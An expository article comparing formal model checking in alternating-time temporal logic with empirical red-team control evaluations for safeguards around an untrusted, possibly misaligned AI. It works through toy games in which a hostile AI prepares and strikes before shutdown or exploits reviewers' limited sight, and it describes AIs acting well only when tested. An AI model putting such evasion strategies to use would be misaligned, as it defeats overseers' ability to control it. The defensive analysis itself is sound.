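# Model Checking Against an Adversarial AI Player Compared with Empirical AI Control Evaluations

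## Two ways to test a safeguard against a hostile AI

Model checking and AI control evaluation both test whether people would stay in control of an AI system that may be working against them. In model checking, a method from computer science, an algorithm decides whether a formal model of a system has a property that the system should have. A control evaluation is an experiment in which testers supply the hostile AI's behaviour and measure how often the safeguards around it fail.

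The concern behind both methods is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an overview written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to the report, it becomes more likely if a system is "misaligned", meaning that its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown.

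An organisation that wants to use a capable AI, for example to write software, usually cannot rule out that the AI is hostile. It can still ask whether its safeguard would hold if the AI were hostile. The safeguard is whatever stands between the AI and harm, including rules, software and human decisions. An AI that a safety analysis assumes to be hostile is called an untrusted AI, a term that does not imply any finding about the AI's motives. Evidence that the safeguard holds can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

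An AI's good behaviour on sample tasks is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because a hostile AI has reason to behave well while people are watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call control-undermining behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Neither method discussed here relies on the AI behaving well during a test. A model checker considers every course of action that the formal model allows the AI, and a control evaluation replaces the AI with a policy designed to attack.

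### Writing the situation down as a game

Model checking against a hostile player needs a game model, which logicians also call a concurrent game structure. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a 2002 article by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, defines this model. It has finitely many players and states, and labels record which facts are true in each state. Each player has a set of available moves in each state. The players move at the same time, and a transition function determines the next state from the current state and the players' combined moves.

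A small example has two players, a human reviewer and an untrusted AI that submits a piece of work. It has four states: *waiting*, *done*, *caught* (a check has exposed harmful work) and *harm*. Play starts in *waiting*, and the other three states are final. The table gives the next state for each pair of moves in *waiting*.

| Reviewer's move | AI submits sound work | AI submits harmful work |
|---|---|---|
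| Release unchecked | done | harm |
| Check, then release if sound | done | caught |
| Refuse to use the work | waiting | waiting |

A run of the game is an infinite sequence of states, q₀, q₁, q₂, and so on. If the game reaches a final state, that state repeats forever. The temporal operator G, for "always", means that something is true in every state, so G ¬harm means that harm never occurs (¬ stands for "not"). The temporal operator F, for "eventually", means that something is true in at least one state, so F done means that the job gets finished at some point. Each can be written in terms of the other, because "always safe" means the same as "not eventually unsafe". F sets no deadline, so a job that takes a million rounds still satisfies F done. An analyst who cares about delay has to add a clock or counter to the model.

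A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives a player's action for everything the player may have observed. Some strategies, such as "always check", need only the current state, while others, such as "refuse the first ten submissions and check the eleventh", need a memory of what has happened. Jamroga and Murano define both kinds in *Module Checking of Strategic Ability* (2015), calling the first memoryless strategies and the second strategies with perfect recall.

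The central formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group of players A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. A strategy meets this condition if φ is true in every run that could occur while A follows it, given all the moves the other players might make. Checking the formula requires no estimate of what the other players want, how clever they are or how likely any of their moves is, so it suits an opponent about whom people know very little.

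### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker takes a game model and a formula and returns a verdict. If the verdict on ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is yes, the checker can also supply a winning strategy for A, because its algorithm works by computing such strategies. If the verdict is no, the useful output is a counterexample that shows how the other players can defeat A.

In the example, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩G ¬harm is true because "always check" is a winning strategy. Checking leads to *done* or *caught* and never to *harm*. The formula ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F done is false, and the counterexample is an AI that always submits harmful work. Against such an AI, the reviewer never reaches *done* and instead ends in *harm*, ends in *caught* or waits forever.

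A negative verdict does not always mean that the AI has a single strategy that beats every strategy of the safeguard. Suppose a guard watches one of two doors while an intruder picks a door at the same moment. Neither has a strategy that is sure to succeed. The verdict for the guard is negative because each of the guard's strategies loses to some reply, and each counterexample shows a reply to one of those strategies.

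Computer scientists first developed model checking for closed systems, whose behavior depends entirely on their own state. But hardware and software components rarely work alone, and during the 1990s several groups turned to open systems, which interact with an environment they do not control. Alur and colleagues, who published a first version of their logic, ATL, in 1997, give the example of processors that share a memory. The logic used for closed systems could express that a given processor will be able to read and write if all the processors cooperate, which they call "collaborative possibility". ATL can also express the stronger property of "adversarial possibility", meaning that the processor gets its memory access no matter what the others do.

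They also show that ATL can express an older problem from control engineering. In 1989, Ramadge and Wonham asked for a controller that keeps a machine in safe states even though the controller cannot control some of the machine's transitions. The ATL formula ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe is true if such a controller exists. The reviewer's safety formula above has the same form, with a person as the controller.

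Module checking, a related technique from the late 1990s, tests whether a property holds however the environment restricts its own choices. Jamroga and Murano explain it with a coffee machine. An ordinary check confirms that the machine can in principle deliver black coffee, but module checking shows that this is not guaranteed to remain possible, because every customer might order white. The environments in this literature are processors and customers, which were not assumed to be malicious. But a guarantee that holds whatever the environment does also covers a malicious one, so a method built for component design can be applied to a hostile AI without changing the mathematics.

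### What a control evaluation measures

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general approach, in which a red team uses proxy AIs and environments to simulate the deployment of a misaligned model. The red team's policy stands in for the untrusted AI, the safeguard runs against it, and the evaluators measure how often the safeguard fails and how much useful work still gets done.

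Control evaluation grew out of security red-teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. AI developers already use red teams widely, mostly to test whether a malicious user can get harmful behaviour out of a model. In a control evaluation, the red team instead takes the place of the model and attacks the safeguard around it. This difference matters because, as UK AISI points out, developers do not design their safeguards against misuse to resist deliberate subversion by a misaligned AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still described AI control as nascent.

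A control evaluation of the reviewer would use a real person with real tools and have the red team submit the work. If harmful work got through in 3 of 200 runs, the failure rate would be 1.5 per cent for that red-team policy, that reviewer and those tasks. The game model had no such rate because, in its table, a check on harmful work always leads to *caught*.

### Why safety needs a measure of usefulness beside it

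The reviewer can also satisfy G ¬harm by refusing everything. A policy of never using the AI fully passes any test that measures only safety.

A component can often satisfy an "always not" formula by doing nothing. In one of Jamroga and Murano's examples, a cleaning robot moves between two cubicles through a gate that somebody else operates. By staying where it is, the robot can guarantee that the other cubicle never gets cleaned. In a second version of their coffee machine, the component that pours the coffee can ignore all requests and so guarantee that no customer ever receives any. Both verdicts are correct, but a machine that behaved this way would be useless. Control evaluations have the same weakness when they report only a failure rate, since a safeguard that rejects every output has no failures.

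The trade-off can also take milder forms than total refusal. Bengio and colleagues note in the international report that confining an AI agent to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the outside world, reduces both the harm it can do and the range of tasks it can carry out directly. They list the tension between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the main difficulties for policymakers.

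One way to count both at once is the Safe Success Rate, which Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies of agents built on language models, define as

Safe Success Rate = (tasks completed correctly and without breaking the safety property) ÷ (all tasks).

Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. The safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Counting only blocked actions would have made the safeguard look excellent. These figures may well not carry over to other agents, since they come from a single study and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, but the reason for counting whole tasks does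 not depend on them.

A combined score of 90 per cent could mean that a tenth of the tasks were left undone or that a tenth ended in disaster. These are very different results for an organisation deciding whether to deploy a possibly hostile AI, so a control evaluation does better to report the failure rate and the usefulness separately.

In model checking the analyst has to write the demand for usefulness into the formula, and there is a trap here too. The obvious candidate, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F done, is false in the example, and something like it will be false in most realistic models, because a hostile AI can always decline to do good work. No safeguard can force it to be helpful. What people can reasonably require is that the job gets finished if the AI cooperates and that they find out if it does not. In the example this becomes

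⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F (done ∨ caught),

where ∨ stands for "or". Endless refusal fails this test, since the game then stays in *waiting*. Releasing unchecked work fails too, since the AI can answer with harmful work and the game never leaves *harm*. A winning reviewer has to check sooner or later, and must not release anything unchecked before then. The formula does not mention harm at all, and yet it excludes harm, because *harm* is a final state from which neither *done* nor *caught* is reachable.

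### Three points of comparison

The two methods can now be compared on their threat assumptions, their coverage and the credibility of their worst-case claims.

Threat assumptions are what an analysis assumes the AI can do. In a game model, the AI can combine its listed moves with unlimited skill, but it has no other moves. If the reviewer's table has no entry for "tamper with the checking tool", no strategy of the AI includes tampering, and the verdict does not cover it. In a control evaluation, the AI can do whatever the red team thinks of and manages to carry out in the test environment, which may include actions no modeller would have listed. But the simulated AI is only as skilful as the red team.

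Coverage is the share of the AI's possible strategies to which a result applies. A positive ATL verdict applies to every strategy in the model, including ones nobody has imagined. A control evaluation directly covers only the policies that the red team tried, and extending the result to untried policies requires a further argument about how good the search was. This difference matters in practice, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rates red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but adds that red teams sometimes miss them.

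Credibility concerns whether a result carries over to the real deployment. A worst-case guarantee holds for every strategy of the AI within stated assumptions, so it is only as credible as those assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report* objects that mathematical safety proofs about AI models assume the deployment context matches the test context, and that nobody can yet scale them to large models. The objection about scale has less force against game models. They treat the AI as a player that may take any action on a list, so the analysis does not need to prove anything about the neural network inside. Only the description of the safeguard and its surroundings has to stay small enough to analyse. The objection about context applies in full. The reviewer's guarantee depends on a single cell of the table, the one in which a check always catches harmful work, and computation on the model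 cannot show whether real reviewers are that good. A red team can test that assumption, but even if it fails to get past the reviewer, a more capable attacker might succeed.

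## How a model checker decides what people can enforce

Let H stand for the people who operate the safeguard. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ is true if they have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the other players do. There are infinitely many strategies when strategies can use memory, but a model checker can still settle the formula with a short computation, because it works backwards from the bad states one round at a time instead of listing strategies.

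### What the formula claims

Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, fit the definition into one line. For a state q and the group H, it reads

q ⊨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ if and only if ∃ s ∀ ρ ∈ Out(q, s): ρ ⊨ φ.

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and s is a strategy of the people. Out(q, s) is the set of runs ρ that start in q and can occur while the people follow s.

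If "for every" came before "there is", the formula would mean only that for every way the AI might behave, the people have a strategy that succeeds. That claim is much weaker, because the people could choose their strategy after learning what the AI will do. The guard who can watch only one of two doors satisfies the weaker claim but not the ATL formula.

Alur and colleagues also describe the semantics as a game between a protagonist, who plays for H, and an antagonist, who plays for everyone else. In each round the protagonist chooses first and the antagonist replies, so a positive verdict holds even against an AI that knows the people's strategy in advance and foresees every move they make.

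### From one round to forever

The basic step of the computation looks only one round ahead. For a set of states Z, Pre_H(Z) is the set of states in which H has a move that takes the game into Z whatever the others do:

Pre_H(Z) = {q : ∃ move h of H ∀ move a of the others, δ(q, h, a) ∈ Z},

where δ is the transition function. Control engineers call these states the controllable predecessors of Z. They are easy to read off a table in which the people choose the row and the AI chooses the column: a state belongs to Pre_H(Z) if at least one row lies entirely inside Z. In the reviewer example, *waiting* belongs to Pre_H({done, caught}) because the row "check, then release if sound" contains only those two states.

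To decide ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe, the model checker repeats this step:

1. Let Z be the set of all safe states.
2. Delete from Z every state that is not in Pre_H(Z).
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The people can enforce safety from exactly the states that remain. In each of these states, they have a move that keeps the game within the set, so they can stay safe forever by making such a move every round. They don't need to remember earlier rounds, because the right move depends only on the current state.

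If the first round deletes a state, the AI can answer any move the people make there with one that leads straight to harm. If the second round deletes a state, the AI can answer any move there with one that leads to harm or to a state deleted in the first round. By the same reasoning, if round k deletes a state, then for any strategy the people commit to there, some behaviour of the AI brings harm within k steps. The loop must end, because the model has finitely many states and each round except the last deletes at least one.

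Goranko (2024), in *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems*, derives the loop from an equivalence:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩G φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G φ,

where X means "in the next state". People can keep φ true forever if φ is true now and they can move to a state from which they can again keep it true forever. The set of such states is the largest set that satisfies this equation, which mathematicians call a greatest fixed point, so the computation starts with too many states and removes some. For "eventually" the computation runs the other way. It starts with the goal states and adds states from which people can force the game into the set built so far. In the reviewer example, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F (done ∨ caught) starts with those two states, adds *waiting* in the first round and then stops.

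### The access game

A slightly larger game shows what the loop can find. It has five states: *no access*, *access*, *prepared* (the AI has an attack ready), *off* and *harm*. In *no access*, the people may grant access or withhold it, and the AI has no choice to make. *Off* and *harm* are final. In *access* and *prepared*, both sides move at the same time, as follows.

| State | People's move | AI's harmless move (work, or hold back) | AI's harmful move (prepare, or strike) |
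|---|---|---|---|
| access | wait | access | prepared |
| access | stop | off | off |
| prepared | wait | prepared | harm |
| prepared | stop | off | version 1: harm; version 2: off |

In version 1, stopping in *prepared* comes too late to prevent a strike. The loop starts with the four states other than *harm*. The first round deletes *prepared* because both of its rows contain *harm*, and keeps *access*, whose rows both pass in this round. In the second round, the "wait" row of *access* fails because it can lead to *prepared*, which has been deleted. The "stop" row still passes, so *access* stays in the set. Nothing else changes, and the loop ends with *no access*, *access* and *off*.

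⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe therefore holds from the start of the game, but the winning strategies are not much use. The people can either withhold access forever or grant it and stop immediately, so the AI never gets a round in which to work.

Alur and colleagues describe a similar case with a train and a railway gate controller. The train can ask for permission to enter, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Once the controller grants it, the train chooses the next move. If the loop checks whether the controller can keep the train out forever, it deletes the state in which the train has permission and keeps the earlier ones. As in version 1, the controller can guarantee the outcome only before the grant takes effect.

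An organisation that wants to use the AI needs a stronger property, that harm never occurs and access stays on for at least one round. The second condition, called *used*, holds if the game is in *access* at some point and in *access* or *prepared* one round later. The round counts even if the AI spends it preparing an attack, because people cannot force the AI to work.

In version 1 the combined property is false. To use the access, the people must at some point choose "wait" in *access*. The AI may then prepare, and from *prepared* they can no longer enforce safety. The people can enforce either half alone, safety by stopping at once and *used* by granting access and waiting. Being able to enforce two properties separately doesn't mean they can enforce both together, since the two strategies may be incompatible.

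Version 2 changes one cell so that stopping in *prepared* takes effect before the strike. That state now has a row without *harm*, so the loop deletes nothing. People can still enforce safety from either state that can follow "wait" in *access*, and the combined property is true. A winning strategy is to grant access, wait while the AI works and stop as soon as the game enters *prepared*. This works only if people can tell *prepared* from *access*. Standard ATL assumes they can, because its strategies take the true state as input.

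The two versions describe the same people and the same AI with the same moves. They differ only in whether a shutdown or a strike takes effect first, and the analyst has to determine the order from the real system.

### Stating a combined goal

Basic ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨H⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩*used* therefore tests whether H can enforce each condition separately. It is true in version 1, even though no single strategy there achieves both. Testing for a single strategy requires ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(G safe ∧ *used*), which belongs to ATL*, a logic that allows any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨H⟩⟩.

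The richer logic, ATL*, takes longer to check. Alur and colleagues prove that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although for formulas of bounded length it is still polynomial in the size of the model. Players can also need memory to achieve goals in ATL*. In Goranko's example, a player has to visit two different places, and a rule based only on the current position may send the player to the same one every time.

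The access game doesn't need the extra power, because a series of ATL queries gives the same answer. The checker first computes the states from which people can enforce safety. It then checks whether people in *access* have a move that leaves access on and is certain to lead to one of those states. Finally, it checks whether people can reach *access* safely.

Tools for the full logic still rely on the deletion loop. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for ATL*. For runs that end after finitely many steps, it translates the goal into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the goal. It pairs each state of the game with each state of the automaton, then applies the loop to the pairs.

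### Why the computation is fast

Alur and colleagues give a running time of O(m · ℓ) for a game with m transitions and an ATL formula of length ℓ, so the time grows at most in proportion to m times ℓ. The count m includes every combination of moves in every state. The access game has 12 transitions: two in *no access*, four each in *access* and *prepared*, and one in each final state.

A simple version of the loop already runs in polynomial time, because computing Pre_H(Z) takes one reading of the table and, with n states, the loop can delete something at most n times. To reach the better bound, Alur and colleagues split each round in two by inserting an extra state after each move of H, in which the opponent chooses its reply. This produces a turn-based game of size proportional to m, which an older algorithm solves in linear time. A formula with nested ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operators needs one such computation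 for each operator, starting with the innermost.

The model checker does far less computation than a search through strategies would. Suppose a game has 40 states and each side has two moves in every state. The table has 160 entries, but the people have 2⁴⁰ memoryless strategies, about 1.1 trillion. The model checker doesn't have to try each one because, with full information, the people's choice in one state doesn't restrict their choice in another. If they cannot tell two states apart, they must act the same way in both, so their choices are no longer independent and the problem is harder.

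"Polynomial" here refers to the size of the table, which may be far larger than the description it comes from. A system with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that the number of players matters too. Ten players with two moves each produce 1,024 combinations in a single state. A compact model can store the transitions as logical formulas instead of in a table, but the same researchers prove that model checking then belongs to a complexity class that computer scientists believe lies beyond polynomial time.

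A checker may not need the whole table. In *CGAAL*, Carlsen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) present a tool that starts from the initial state, explores only what the answer seems to depend on and stops once the answer for that state is certain. When it could stop early, it was often 10 to 1,000 times faster than PRISM-games, an established tool. They caution that the comparison is not completely fair because PRISM-games specialises in games that involve chance.

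### How a negative verdict yields an attack

The loop deletes a state only after finding, for each move open to the people, a reply by the AI that leads to harm or to a state already deleted. If the checker saves these replies, they form a plan of attack for the AI. In version 1, the saved reply in *prepared* is "strike", whether the people wait or stop.

Suppose an organisation using version 1 adopts a rule that people must leave access on for at least one round. The analyst can model the rule by removing "stop" from the people's moves in that round. The model checker then returns a negative verdict on ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe from *access*, and the saved replies are "prepare" followed by "strike", with harm occurring two rounds after access begins.

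A complete counterexample usually has to contain more than one run. ATL has a second operator, written H, for what a group cannot avoid, and "people cannot enforce safety" is the same statement as HF harm. Carlsen and colleagues define this to mean that for every strategy of H, some run consistent with that strategy reaches *harm*. A complete counterexample therefore needs a branching plan with a reply to each thing the people might do.

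Many tools do less than that. *Producing explanations for rich logics* (Busard and Pecheur, 2018) reports that standard model checkers such as NuSMV produce only single executions for this family of logics, which leaves out information needed to understand the verdict. *Symbolic model checking of multi-modal logics* (Busard, 2017) develops a framework for fuller explanations and applies it to ATL. The tool by Carlsen and colleagues can output a strategy after a positive verdict, but only for certain formulas. So the computation always contains the information needed to construct an attack, but an analyst may have to extract it.

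### When neither side can force the result

⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm can both be false, as with the guard and the two doors. Suppose an AI in *prepared* can strike by either of two routes, and the people can block only one route each round. A blocked strike leads to *off*, and an unblocked strike leads to *harm*.

| People's move | AI strikes by route 1 | AI strikes by route 2 |
|---|---|---|
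| Block route 1 | off | harm |
| Block route 2 | harm | off |

The loop deletes this state because both rows contain *harm*. But neither column is all *harm*, so the AI has no move that is sure to succeed either.

*From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) shows that tables like this one are the source of the problem. It calls a table determined if, however you divide its outcomes into wins for the row player and wins for the column player, there is either a full row of wins for the row player or a full column of wins for the column player. If every state in a game without chance has a determined table, then one side has a winning strategy in the whole game, for a very wide range of goals. Games in which players take turns always have determined tables, because only one player has a choice in each state.

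Both versions of the access game also pass the test, even though the players move simultaneously. The combined property is false in version 1, so the AI must have a single strategy that defeats it, which is to prepare whenever it has access and strike whenever it is prepared. Against this strategy, people who never grant access or who stop at once stay safe but don't use the AI, while people who wait suffer harm.

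In the two-route state, by contrast, the negative verdict depends on the AI's ability to anticipate the people's choice, which they can take away by choosing at random. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) discusses the standard case, "matching pennies", in which a player and an opponent called the Devil each name heads or tails, and the player wins if the two agree. By choosing at random, the player wins with probability 1/2 even if the Devil knows this plan. Likewise, people who block a route at random stop a single strike half the time, provided the AI cannot see which route they have blocked.

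If H has several members, what they can enforce also depends on whether they can share randomness. Brice and colleagues add a teammate and require all three choices to agree. If the Devil had to commit first, the team could win with probability at least 1/2. When the team commits first and each member flips a private coin, it can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. A shared coin that the Devil cannot see raises this to 1/2.

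Repetition can widen the gap between ATL's verdict and the actual odds even further. Bordais and colleagues describe a game in which two players choose simultaneously between two moves. If the choices match, the round starts again, and if they differ, the first player reaches the goal. By choosing at random, the first player has an even chance of reaching the goal in each round, whatever the opponent does. The chance of not having reached it after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and it shrinks towards zero as play continues. Under ATL, the first player still cannot enforce the goal, because in one possible run the opponent matches every choice.

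## Human players with limited sight, memory and effort

The winning strategy in version 2 of the access game works only for people who can see that the AI has an attack ready. ATL's ideal players can always see this, and their strategies can include a separate instruction for every possible history of the game. These assumptions are reasonable for a program with direct access to the system, but a human reviewer sees only part of the situation, remembers only part of the past and can follow only a limited number of rules.

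A person with full sight can enforce anything that a person with limited sight can, by ignoring the extra information. So if ideal people cannot keep the modelled system safe, real people cannot either. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) uses this fact to get an upper bound on what players with limited information can achieve. A finding that ideal people can keep the system safe may not hold for real people, and a safety case would rely on findings of this kind.

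### Same view, same action

Logicians model limited sight by giving each player a relation ∼ between states, where q ∼ q′ means that a player in state q considers it possible that the state is q′. Jamroga and Dix's *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* requires this relation to divide the states into groups, so that all the states in a group look the same to the player. The player must also have the same moves in every state of a group, since a difference in moves would let the player tell the states apart. A strategy s is uniform if q ∼ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).

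That definition covers memoryless strategies, which depend only on what the player sees now. For strategies with recall, *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) compares whole histories. Two histories look alike to a player if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step. The player must choose the same action after any two such histories.

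Jamroga and Dix show the effect of uniformity with a card game between two robots, *a* and *b*. The game uses an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats both other cards, and the king beats the queen. Each robot gets one card and sees only its own. Robot *a* may then swap its card for the one left over, while *b* may change the ranking so that the queen beats the ace. Suppose *a* holds the ace. If *b* has the king, *a* should keep the ace, which wins whatever *b* does. If *b* has the queen, *a* should swap the ace for the king, because *b* can make the queen beat the ace. Robot *a* cannot tell which card *b* has, and neither keeping nor swapping guarantees a win in both cases.

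The same thing happens in version 2 of the access game if people cannot tell *access* from *prepared*, perhaps because their screen shows a working system in both cases. A memoryless uniform strategy must give the same instruction in both states. If the instruction is "wait", the AI can prepare and then strike. If it is "stop", people end the access in its first round and get no use from it. People therefore cannot enforce both safety and at least one round of use, although under ATL they can if they have full sight.

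Remembering one step is enough to change this. People grant access, wait once and stop in the next round. After the wait, they do not know whether the game is in *access* or *prepared*, but stopping is safe in both, and by then access has stayed on for the required round.

Memory only partly makes up for limited sight. People who could recognise *prepared* could let a well-behaved AI work forever, but those who rely on memory have to stop after one round however well it behaves, because the AI could strike during a second wait. The number of rounds they can allow depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, so if preparation took ten rounds, people who can count could safely allow ten.

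Whether a strategy works also depends on what people know at the start. Jamroga and Dix count a strategy as successful only if it works from every state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the current one. People who take over a system that is already running cannot rule out that the AI has an attack ready, so even waiting once is unsafe for them. "Wait once, then stop" works from *no access* because people can recognise that state and, in the model, the AI cannot prepare anything there.

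### What hidden information does to the computation

The deletion loop cannot answer these questions, because it checks each state separately for a good move. In version 2 it would accept "wait" in *access* and "stop" in *prepared*, a combination that no uniform strategy contains. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) notes that straightforward fixed-point algorithms of this kind do not, in general, work for strategies under imperfect information.

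Jamroga and Dix describe another method for memoryless strategies. The checker guesses a uniform strategy, removes every transition that the strategy rules out, and tests whether all the remaining paths satisfy the goal. The removal and the test are fast, but the number of possible strategies may be enormous.

Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, presented limited memory as a realistic compromise with reasonable complexity, but the complexity is high compared with that of the deletion loop. According to Jamroga and Dix, Schobbens proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Schobbens also proved that a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems is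 enough, which places the problem in the class Δ₂P.

Jamroga and Dix first claimed that the problem was no harder than NP. They later found an error in their treatment of negation and proved that the problem is Δ₂P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in Δ₂P, a class that contains NP. They measure size by the number of transitions and the length of the formula. The problem is NP-hard even with a single ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operator and two players who take turns.

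Their proof of NP-hardness turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". In the game, an opponent picks a clause. The player picks a variable from it, declares the variable true or false, and wins if this makes the clause hold. With full sight the player can always win, because it can call x₁ true in one clause and false in another. But all states that concern the same variable look alike to the player, so a uniform strategy must give the same answer for that variable every time. So the player has a winning uniform strategy exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

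Recall helped the people in the access game, but it makes the general problem harder. A single player with recall can keep a list of the states the game might be in. After one wait in the access game, the list is *access* and *prepared*. A model checker can treat each list as one state of a new game and run the deletion loop on that game, although n states can produce almost 2ⁿ lists. One such list isn't enough for two people who see different things, because what each should do depends on what the other has seen.

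Dima and Ţiplea prove that the general problem is undecidable for such groups, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues had announced this in 2002, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis, but nobody had published a proof. Dima and Ţiplea's proof needs only three players and a goal as simple as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe. Two of the players have to keep a fact called *ok* true forever, and each of them sees only whether one particular label, different for each player, holds in the current state.

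For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, Dima and Ţiplea build a game in which the pair can keep *ok* true exactly when the machine never halts. Different histories of the game represent different cells of the machine's tape. One player cannot tell a cell from its neighbour on one side, and the other player cannot tell it from its neighbour on the other side. Each player must act the same way in histories that look the same to them, so their choices carry information along the tape, and they can keep *ok* true only by simulating the machine correctly. An algorithm that solved all such games would also decide whether an arbitrary program runs forever, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

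Some safeguards that involve two people can still be analysed despite the theorem. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable for some classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, in which the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A supervisor who sees the reviewer's whole screen and more would fit this pattern, but two reviewers who watch separate parts of the system would not.

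Another way to deal with undecidability is to limit the players' memory. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone check a version of the problem with bounded recall, where the answer can be true, false or undefined. An answer of true or false also holds for players with unlimited recall. The limit has to be explicit, since *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) reports that the problem is decidable for bounded strategies but remains undecidable if strategies merely have to be finite.

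### Strategies short enough to follow

Bounding the complexity of strategies is also a reasonable way to model people. *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) gives the example of a ticket machine at a railway station. Even if some sequence of button presses produces the right ticket, the machine is useless in practice if the strategy is too complex for most customers to follow.

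They therefore define a natural strategy as an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The player goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies. The last rule has the condition ⊤, which is always true, so there is always something to do. For the ticket machine, one strategy is:

1. If ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected, select.
2. If ¬ticket ∧ selected, pay.
3. If ⊤, do nothing.

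The strategy's size is the total number of symbols in its conditions, here 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. Rule 2 is used only when rule 1 does not apply, so its condition can be shortened to ¬ticket, which reduces the size to 8. In the resulting logic, NatATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that group A has a natural strategy of size at most k that makes φ true whatever the others do. The limit applies only to A, so the opponent remains as capable as in ordinary ATL.

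Natural strategies can also have recall, in which case a condition describes a pattern in the history. Suppose that *access* and *prepared* look alike in the access game, and that both states carry the label *on*. The winning strategy becomes "if the last two states were *on*, stop; otherwise, if the current state is *on*, wait; otherwise, grant access". In the logic, the first condition is the regular expression ⊤\*·on·on, where ⊤\* matches any earlier history.

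This notation limits what a player can see, because conditions can mention only labels. A memoryless rule list therefore has to treat two states with the same labels alike. Jamroga and colleagues point out that memory makes no difference to what players can enforce in ordinary ATL with full information, but it does in NatATL. In their example, the player needs different actions in two unlabelled states and can tell them apart only by the labels seen earlier, so the player can win with recall but not without it.

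An analyst can therefore hide a state from the people by leaving out the label that identifies it. But all members of the group draw their conditions from the same labels, so this method cannot represent two people who see different things. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) keeps a separate observation relation in a more expressive logic. Model checking this logic with natural strategies of size at most k is PSPACE-complete, even with recall. This means an algorithm can solve it in polynomial memory, though it may take a very long time. Without the size limit, no algorithm solves the problem in general.

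### Adding effort and partial success

A short rule can still take a lot of effort to follow. For example, a reviewer told to "check every submission" may run out of time. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a logic called HumanATL[F]. Each action uses a fixed amount of a resource, and the group has a supply b that it cannot refill. In the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k_≤b φ, group A pursues φ with a natural strategy whose size is at most k and whose actions use at most b in total.

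Suppose a reviewer faces an endless series of submissions, each check uses one unit of effort, and the budget is 20 units. If refusing work takes no effort, the reviewer can safely check 20 submissions and refuse the rest. If the only move that takes no effort is releasing work unchecked, no strategy within the budget is safe, because the AI can submit sound work until the budget runs out and harmful work afterwards. In ordinary ATL, the reviewer has a safe strategy under both arrangements, because an ideal reviewer can check forever. The size limit also matters, because unless the model has a label for an exhausted budget, the rule "check 20, then refuse" needs a condition that counts to 20, which a regular expression has to spell out.

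HumanATL[F] also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" turns x into 1 − x. For a goal that should always hold, the value of the formula is

max over strategies s, min over paths π that s allows, min over moments j of the degree of ψ at moment j of π.

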